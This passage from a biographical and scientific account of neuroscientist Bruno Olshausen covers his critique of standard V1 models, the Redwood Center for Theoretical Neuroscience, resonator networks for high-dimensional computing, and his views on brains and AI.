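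Johnson and Olshausen examined the early signals further in *The earliest EEG signatures of object recognition in a cued-target task* (2005). In a cued-target task, people know in advance which object to look for. The brain's responses to targets and nontargets soon diverge, which could reflect either the visual analysis of the object or a decision made after it. They concluded from three sets of experiments that the early differences were "postsensory", meaning that they arose after the visual analysis. These differences therefore do not show directly when the visual system recognized the object.

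Rufin VanRullen and Thorpe had already tried to rule out low-level differences in a 2001 study that used the same photographs of animals and vehicles as targets in one task and nontargets in another. They still found a difference between targets and nontargets at about 150 milliseconds. This is good evidence that people can sort scenes into broad categories very quickly, although more detailed recognition may take longer. The later signal that Johnson and Olshausen found leaves time for feedback but does not show that the brain uses it.

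### The estimate that 85% of V1 is unexplained

By this time physiologists had a standard model of V1 neurons. The model filters the image with the neuron's receptive field, normalizes the result by the activity of neighboring neurons, and applies a simple function such as a threshold to give a firing rate. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field asked how much of V1 this model explains and named five problems: biased sampling, biased stimuli, biased theories, interdependence and context, and "ecological deviance". Olshausen's *Publications* lists the paper as a revision of a book chapter titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing?"

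Sampling is biased because experimenters traditionally move an electrode through the cortex until they find an active neuron. This favors large neurons, neurons that respond to the test pattern and neurons that fire often. Estimates of the brain's energy use imply an average of about one spike per second or less in primate cortex, yet many published recordings show higher rates even without a stimulus. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides from 2004, illustrated the effect with an exponential distribution of firing rates. If the mean rate is μ, the fraction of neurons that fire faster than a threshold θ is

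e^(−θ/μ)

If the population's mean firing rate is one spike per second, an experimenter who misses every neuron that fires more slowly than that will find only 37% of the population and measure an average rate of two spikes per second.

Experiments on V1 usually use bars, spots and gratings as stimuli. Responses to these patterns would be enough to predict a linear neuron's response to any image, but V1 neurons are nonlinear, and no general method exists for characterizing a nonlinear system. Testing every image is also impossible, since a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 levels of gray has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Olshausen and Field recommended using natural scenes because these are most likely to reveal the nonlinearities that matter for vision.

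Olshausen and David Field thought theories of V1 were biased because researchers prefer to publish data that fit a neat explanation. For example, the division into simple and complex cells may partly reflect how experimenters test and classify neurons. Theories of edge detection also leave out the problem of inferring three-dimensional surfaces from a flat image, which Olshausen considered one of the hardest in vision.

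Interdependence is a problem because V1 neurons receive most of their input from other cortical neurons. In layer 4, where signals from the eyes arrive, less than 5% of the excitatory input comes from the relay that carries those signals. Olshausen and Field estimated that 60–80% of the variance in a layer 4 neuron's response depends on inputs other than the relay.

They used "ecological deviance" to mean that neurons' responses to natural scenes deviate from the model's predictions. With Charles Gray's laboratory at Montana State University, Olshausen had mapped receptive fields in anesthetized cats and used them to predict responses to film clips, including one from *The Big Lebowski*. For most neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was well below 0.5, so the receptive field explained less than a quarter of the variance.

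The estimate of 85% combines the missed neurons with the unexplained variance. In the slides, Olshausen suggested that experimenters miss 5–10% of neurons because their electrical signals are small, 5–10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because they fire slowly. Allowing for overlap, he took 40% of V1 neurons as adequately sampled. Models explained 30–40% of the variance in their responses to natural scenes:

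0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

This leaves 84–88% unexplained. The calculation counts every missed neuron as entirely unexplained. If these neurons behave like the others, the unexplained share falls to 60–70%. It rises to 94% with the highest figures for missed neurons, no overlap and 30% of the variance explained. Variance is also an imperfect measure of function, because some of it may be noise that no model could predict.

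In a second set of slides, *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen gave his own idea of what the rest of V1 might be doing. He treated vision as inference, in which the brain combines ambiguous data from the eyes with prior beliefs about the world. Sparse coding would be one part of this, and another would be learning to separate "what" from "where", the problem of his thesis.

### More favorable views, and later tests

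Olshausen presented the critique at a Society for Neuroscience symposium in November 2005, alongside researchers who were more optimistic about the standard models. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, brought together the views of the speakers and organizers. David Tolhurst, who wrote the part on simple cells, described an experiment that flashed 500 still photographs to ferrets. For the best-predicted cell in the study, a simple cell, a purely linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual responses, with no startling exceptions. Tolhurst argued that the linear model's failures should not be confused with a failure to understand the visual cortex as a whole.

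Jack Gallant reported that the best models predicted about 40% of the explainable variance in V1 responses during simulated natural vision. Explainable variance excludes the part due to noise, which makes it a fairer test of a model than raw variance. Models of retinal cells could explain about 80% of the variance, though mostly for artificial stimuli.

The contributors disagreed about whether they had a satisfactory understanding of what V1 computes. The question was hard to settle because, as Carandini and colleagues pointed out, nobody had yet combined many of the known nonlinear mechanisms in one V1 model and tested it on natural movies. Olshausen doubted that adding these mechanisms would be enough. In the relay before V1, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity and is mainly wrong about its size, whereas models of V1 miss some bursts and predict others that do not occur.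 He thought that explaining a V1 neuron would require recording its neighbors at the same time.

Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, used probes with 32 recording sites to sample all layers of V1 at once in anesthetized cats. They showed long natural movies and tried to predict whether each of 103 cells would fire in each 20-millisecond window. Their score was the chance that a model would rank a window with a spike above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A flexible nonlinear model beat the linear one for 94 cells, but most scores stayed close to 0.5. The share of cells that reached 0.6 varied by layer:

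| Layer of V1 | Cells scoring at least 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 8% |

The result supports the claim that the usual models fit some kinds of V1 cell much better than others. It is a weaker test of the claim about quiet neurons, because Köster and Olshausen included only cells that fired more than once per second. The cats' responsiveness also changed within minutes, and the movie used to fit the models was shown about an hour apart from the repeated clip used to estimate how predictable each cell was.

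The Allen Institute in Seattle later surveyed nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, less than 10% responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something but were more specialized than the model allows, and the rest did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. This agrees with Olshausen and Field's warning about sampling, but it does not confirm their 85% figure. The textbook model came from studies of cats and primates, which, unlike mice, see sharply at the center of gaze. The survey also included visual areas beyond V1, and it counted the neurons that fit a model rather than measuring explained variance.

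Predictions of V1 responses have improved since 2005. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues used deep neural networks to account for about half of the explainable variance in the responses of monkey V1 neurons to still images. Such networks have many adjustable parameters, so predicting responses well does not by itself explain what V1 is for.

### The Redwood Neuroscience Institute

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded the private Redwood Neuroscience Institute (RNI) in Menlo Park in April 2002. According to the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *History*, its goal was a theoretical framework for the thalamo-cortical system, made up of the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. Olshausen joined that year as a principal investigator while keeping his post at Davis, and he had been dividing his time between the two for three years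 when the V1 paper appeared.

The staff worked in a small office above a café. They included Tony Bell, who had found edge-like filters with independent component analysis, and Pentti Kanerva, whose memory research had drawn Olshausen to NASA 15 years earlier. Kanerva developed models that represent information as random patterns in high-dimensional spaces. Fritz Sommer worked at the institute on the sparse coding network that reproduced a wider range of V1 receptive fields.

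Some work counted against the efficient-coding account of V1. Matthias Bethge compared how well independent component analysis and simpler methods remove redundancy from natural images. He found that the edge filters produced by independent component analysis improved on the best simpler method by less than 2%. If so, redundancy reduction does little to explain why the brain would use edge filters, though sparse codes may have other advantages, such as saving energy.

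In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, Hawkins set out his own theory that the cortex is a memory that constantly predicts its input. He and Dileep George turned the idea into a model called Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which became the basis of the company Numenta.

In July 2005 RNI, which the Strauss-Hawkins Trust had funded, gave its assets to UC Berkeley to create the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, and most of the staff moved there. According to the center, the gift funds an endowment that supports the center's programs, as well as the graduate program and administration of Berkeley's Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute. Olshausen left Davis to direct the center and became an associate professor in the Helen Wills institute and the School of Optometry.

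The center held its inaugural symposium on October 7, 2005. Barlow gave the first lecture, "The Roles of Theory, Commonsense, and Guesswork in Neuroscience", and a panel discussed the prospects for mathematical theories in the field. Hawkins, by then at Numenta, spoke at the banquet on the "Prospects and Problems of Cortical Theory", according to the program of the *Redwood Center Inaugural Symposium*.

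## Directing the Redwood Center since 2005

Olshausen became a full professor at Berkeley in 2010, still in the Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute and the School of Optometry. He is also affiliated with the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. Bannai and Chuang named him as the center's director in *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring* (December 2025), and he listed the center as an affiliation on a July 2026 paper.

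### How the center works

Most members of the center are theorists with a background in physics, mathematics or computer science. They build models of perception, learning and movement, and help laboratories design experiments and analyze recordings. The panels at the center's 20th anniversary symposium in July 2025 covered its three areas: neuroscience, theory and machine intelligence. The center's work in machine intelligence uses ideas from the other two areas to build systems that sense, reason or act.

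The center is known for its seminars, where the audience interrupts freely. One former member recalled a speaker who had reached only the third of 25 slides after an hour. In an undated biographical sketch, Olshausen says the center has four laboratories and about 20 students and postdocs. By December 2025 it had six principal investigators, according to Bannai and Chuang.

The center has an endowment and research grants from sources including the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, according to its *People at the Redwood Center*.

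### Students, companies and honors

By his own count, Olshausen has supervised 20 doctoral theses and 10 postdocs. He created courses on neural computation at Davis and later at Berkeley, which hundreds of students and postdocs have taken. People from his laboratory have become professors at the University of Washington, Georgia Tech and elsewhere. Others have co-founded companies, including Nervana Systems, a maker of deep learning software and chips that Intel bought in 2016, and Bay Labs, which applied deep learning to ultrasound images of the heart. Olshausen also co-founded IQ Engines, an image recognition company, and sat on its board from 2006 until 2013, when Yahoo bought it.

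The program for the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *10th Anniversary Symposium* (2015) lists speakers from Nervana, Bay Labs and Google. The Google speaker, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had written several papers with Olshausen. His talk, "Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics", has the same title as the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, the method behind many later image generators.

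Olshausen was a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research from 2008 to 2019 and spent 2008–09 at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. He gave the keynote lecture at the Vision Sciences Society's 2015 meeting. He was an editor of the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* for 16 years.

### Symbols as long vectors

Much of Olshausen's later work is in high-dimensional computing, also called hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as very long vectors. Pentti Kanerva, whose Sparse Distributed Memory Olshausen had studied at NASA, was one of its pioneers. In a common version, each symbol is a random list of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1. Two random vectors agree in about half their places, so their dot product divided by their length N is close to zero, typically about 1/√N in magnitude. For N = 10,000 that is 0.01, compared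 with 1 for a vector and itself. Symbols therefore remain easy to tell apart even with a lot of noise.

Adding vectors forms a set, because the sum resembles each of its members. Multiplying them element by element, written ⊙, binds them into a single item that resembles none of them. Multiplying the product by one of its factors again cancels that factor, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. A scene with a red 8 on the left and a pink 3 on the right could be

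scene = red ⊙ eight ⊙ left + pink ⊙ three ⊙ right

Multiplying the scene by red ⊙ left gives "eight" plus a remainder that looks like noise, and comparing the result with the ten stored digit vectors identifies the 8. This works only if the color and position are already known. To find all the factors of a product at once, programs had usually tried every combination.

### Resonator networks

*Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) presented a faster method. Paxon Frady and Spencer Kent developed it with Olshausen and Fritz Sommer, who had come to Berkeley from the Redwood Neuroscience Institute.

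Suppose that s = x ⊙ y ⊙ z, where x comes from a codebook (a list of possible vectors) of 100 colors, y from one of 100 shapes and z from one of 100 positions. There are 100³, or one million, combinations, and testing them one at a time would take about 500,000 attempts on average. A resonator network instead keeps one guess for each factor, x̂, ŷ and ẑ, and updates them in turn:

1. Each guess starts as the sum of all 100 vectors in its codebook, with every element reduced to +1 or −1 according to its sign.
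2. To improve x̂, the network multiplies s by ŷ and ẑ. Multiplication distributes over addition, so ŷ ⊙ ẑ approximately contains all 10,000 pairs of shape and position. The correct pair cancels out of s and leaves x, while the other pairs add noise.
3. The network compares the result with each of the 100 colors, adds the colors together in proportion to how well they match, and keeps only the signs. This is the new x̂.
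4. It updates ŷ in the same way from s, the new x̂ and ẑ, and then updates ẑ.
5. It repeats the cycle until the guesses stop changing, then picks the closest vector in each codebook.

In symbols, the update for color is

x̂ ← sign(X Xᵀ (s ⊙ ŷ ⊙ ẑ))

where the columns of X are the 100 color vectors. Multiplying by Xᵀ measures the matches and multiplying by X forms the weighted sum. This is nearly the same operation as in the Hopfield network that served as the memory in Olshausen's thesis, but here the output goes to the other two guesses instead of back to itself.

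At first the correct color matches only slightly better than the rest. But a slightly better guess about color reduces the noise in the next estimate of shape, which improves the estimate of position. In simulations, the guesses fluctuate for a while and then settle on the answer at almost the same time.

### Capacity and failures

Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, measured how large a problem the method can handle. They defined capacity as the largest number of combinations, M, for which the network finds at least 99% of the factors. They also limited the number of cycles to one-thousandth of M, or 1,000 cycles for a million combinations. For three codebooks, the measurements fit the curve

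M ≈ 2.0N² − 3,549N + 1,230,000

By this formula, vectors of about 1,700 elements are long enough for the million combinations in the example. For long vectors, doubling the length roughly quadruples the capacity.

This capacity was about 100 times that of six other algorithms, which try to factor by steadily reducing an error. One of the six was the map-seeking circuit, a vision model by David Arathorn. Olshausen had written the foreword to Arathorn's 2002 book. In a speed test with 64,000 combinations and vectors of 1,500 elements, the resonator network eventually solved every problem, while the methods it was compared with failed on about 30%.

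Kent and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong answers where an algorithm can get stuck. For one of the rival methods, they calculated that each wrong combination has a 1 in M chance of being such a trap, where M is the number of possible combinations, so a problem contains about one trap on average. For a resonator network with three factors, the chance is about 1 in 2³ᴺ, which is negligible.

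However, a resonator network may never settle. This is very rare below capacity, and the network usually finds the right answer even when it cycles through a few states. Above capacity, more and more runs keep changing state until the program stops them, and their answers are wrong. When there are far more combinations still, the network settles, but on wrong answers. Capacity falls if one codebook is 10 or 20 times larger than another. But a network working well below capacity can often find the factors even after 30% of the elements of s have changed sign.

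These results come from simulations with random vectors. Kent and colleagues could not derive the curve mathematically or explain why three factors are easier than two or four. Codebooks whose vectors resemble one another could behave differently.

Frady and colleagues also tried the method on pictures of one to three handwritten digits. Each digit had one of seven colors and one of nine positions, which allows 630 objects and about 250 million scenes. They trained an ordinary neural network on 100,000 pictures to turn the pixels into a vector of 500 elements. The resonator network then found the digit, color and position of one object, subtracted that object from the scene vector and repeated the process on what remained. It corrected many of the first network's errors, though these errors increased with the number of digits.

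This is the "what" and "where" problem of Olshausen's thesis, and the new method again deals with one object at a time. It searches for identity and place together, whereas the dynamic routing circuit found a blob first and then identified it. However, the ordinary network did the hardest part of vision, getting from pixels to symbols, and it needed many labeled examples. Frady and colleagues also conceded that dense vectors of +1s and −1s do not look very biological. They suggested that the brain might use sparse vectors and multiply signals in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs.

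### Numbers and places

Olshausen and Kanerva returned to the subject of their NASA years in *Computing With Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2024), written with Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues. A residue number system represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli. With moduli of 3, 5 and 7, the number 20 becomes (2, 0, 6) and 30 becomes (0, 0, 2). Adding the remainders separately for each modulus gives (2, 0, 1), which represents 50, with no carrying from one digit to the next. With these moduli, the system can represent 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 different numbers.

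Kymn and colleagues turned remainders into vectors using points on a circle instead of +1 and −1. For a modulus of 5, each element has a random angle that is a multiple of 72°, and the vector for a number x has each angle multiplied by x. Five times any of these angles is a whole number of turns, so 6 has the same vector as 1. Multiplying a number's vectors for the different moduli gives a single vector for that number. Multiplying the vectors of two numbers adds their angles and therefore adds the numbers. A second operation multiplies the numbers. Earlier schemes of this kind had not offered both addition and multiplication.

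A resonator network recovers the number by factoring its vector into remainders. In the example it needs only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored vectors instead of 105, and the saving grows quickly with more moduli. With two moduli and vectors of 4,096 elements, the network could handle a range of more than two million numbers with at least 95% accuracy. The system has no general way to divide, and finding the larger of two numbers takes more work than it does in binary.

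Christopher Kymn, a graduate student and then a postdoc with Olshausen, applied the same arithmetic to how the brain represents location. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Grid cells in the neighboring entorhinal cortex fire at many locations arranged in a regular grid, and they are grouped into modules with different spacings. A single module's activity is the same at two places a whole number of grid steps apart, just as 1 and 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 5. Several modules together can represent locations across a much larger space.

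*Binding in hippocampal-entorhinal circuits enables compositionality in cognitive maps* (Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which each module holds one remainder, and binding the modules' vectors gives the animal's position. The modules correct one another much as the guesses in a resonator network do. Binding the position to a context vector keeps the same coordinates in two different rooms from being confused. The 2025 paper *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes* describes the resulting map as an index to memories in the hippocampus. The model offers a reason for the brain to use grid cells and makes testable predictions, but Kymn and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

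### Eye movements, colors and contours

Olshausen has also continued to work on vision. The eyes drift constantly, even when a person stares at one point, yet people can see details about as fine as the spacing of the cones, the light receptors used for color and sharp vision. Olshausen published papers on this problem in 2016 and 2020 with Austin Roorda, a Berkeley vision scientist who developed ways to image single cones in the living eye. In their model, one group of neurons estimates the shape of the object, another estimates the eye's movement, and each estimate helps correct the other. The drift can then improve vision, because each part of the image falls on several cones and gaps in the cone array average out.

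Another puzzle is why red, green, blue and yellow look pure while orange looks like a mixture. The retina compares signals from three types of cone, but these comparisons do not match the four pure hues. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), Belsten, Frady and Olshausen simulated the cones' responses to more than 225 million pixels from 503 natural images. They rescaled the data to vary equally in all directions and trained a sparse coding model on single pixels, allowing only positive coefficients. With six basis functions for the three-dimensional color space, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

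The model also suggests why nothing looks reddish green. Red and green point in roughly opposite directions, so using both at once would increase the sparseness penalty while their effects largely canceled. But the match with the pure hues depends on the choice of six basis functions. With four or five, a single yellow-green direction replaced the separate yellow and green ones. Belsten and colleagues also did not model how colors are arranged in space.

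Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, changed an assumption of the 1996 model. Its penalty treated basis functions as independent, although an edge in a natural image often continues into the next patch. Their cost function, in slightly simplified form, is

E = (1/2σ²) Σ [I − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ]² + γ (Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ)

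where σ is the amount of noise in the image, γ sets the weight of the penalties and the coefficients aᵢ cannot be negative. The new part is M. If Mᵢⱼ is negative, units i and j cost less when they are active together, so activity in one encourages activity in the other.

Yun and colleagues trained the model to remove noise from natural images, which is also how diffusion models learn. Units for edges along a common line came to excite one another, much as V1 neurons with similar orientation preferences do through horizontal connections. The model restored long contours that were almost invisible in the noise. It did far better than ordinary sparse coding and nearly as well as standard diffusion models, which are much harder to interpret. Many of its units lost their direct connection to the image and seemed to keep the other units consistent. The model resembles V1 in its general pattern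 of connections, and its value for neuroscience will depend on whether recordings show the same interactions.

### Views on brains and AI

Olshausen thinks neuroscientists are often too quick to test a hypothesis. In the summary of a 2009 talk in the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Bruno A. Olshausen, Ph.D*, he wrote that most hypotheses about perception are far too simple and lead researchers to look at their data "through a narrow lens". He recommended first looking broadly for interesting phenomena. He also called the field "data-rich but theory-poor". His own work combines broad recordings of V1 with models built from mathematical principles.

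In the same talk he said machines were still far from matching a bee's navigation or a jumping spider's ability to recognize patterns. He did not think more storage or speed would solve the problem, because scientists were missing the basic principles of perception.

AI has since advanced very quickly without closely imitating the brain. In 2012 a neural network trained on more than a million labeled photographs easily won the main competition in image recognition. Its design had much in common with the Neocognitron, including the pooling that Olshausen had criticized in his thesis. The biggest change was the amount of data and computing power. Limited storage and speed had been a large part of the problem, at least for recognizing objects. Bannai and Chuang wrote in December 2025 that AI progress was slowing, but in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics.

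This success does not explain how a brain sees, which is Olshausen's main question. He writes in his biographical sketch that sparse coding played an important role in the development of deep networks for image recognition.

His more recent argument concerns energy. A jumping spider lives on roughly one fly a day, and Olshausen told Bannai and Chuang that there is "a stark difference between the data centers powering AI and these small brains". The size of the difference depends on the comparison. Bannai and Chuang cite an estimate of about two watt-hours for a text answer from an AI model. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses two watt-hours in six minutes, so the model, excluding its training, may use less energy than a person who needs an hour to write the same answer. The case for learning from biology is stronger for seeing and moving in real time, which a spider does all day.

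One possible lesson is to tolerate imprecise parts. Olshausen has worked with electrical engineers on tiny, low-power memory devices that store a range of values instead of only 0 and 1. High-dimensional computing can withstand many small errors, so it suits such hardware. Another possible lesson is to let artificial neurons multiply their inputs. Connor Bybee, a former student and postdoc at the center, and his colleagues found that such networks solved some hard problems faster and with fewer connections.

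Olshausen nonetheless warns engineers against copying biology blindly, because machines face "a different set of problems and challenges". In 2024 he and the mathematician Christopher Hillar published *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, a commentary on a 1943 paper that borrowed from biology selectively. The paper, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, reduced the neuron to a unit that fires when enough of its inputs are active. With two inputs, a threshold of two makes the unit compute "and", and a threshold of one makes it compute "or". The paper left out almost everything else known about real neurons, yet John von Neumann drew on its notation in his 1945 design for a stored-program computer, and artificial neural networks descend from the same idea.
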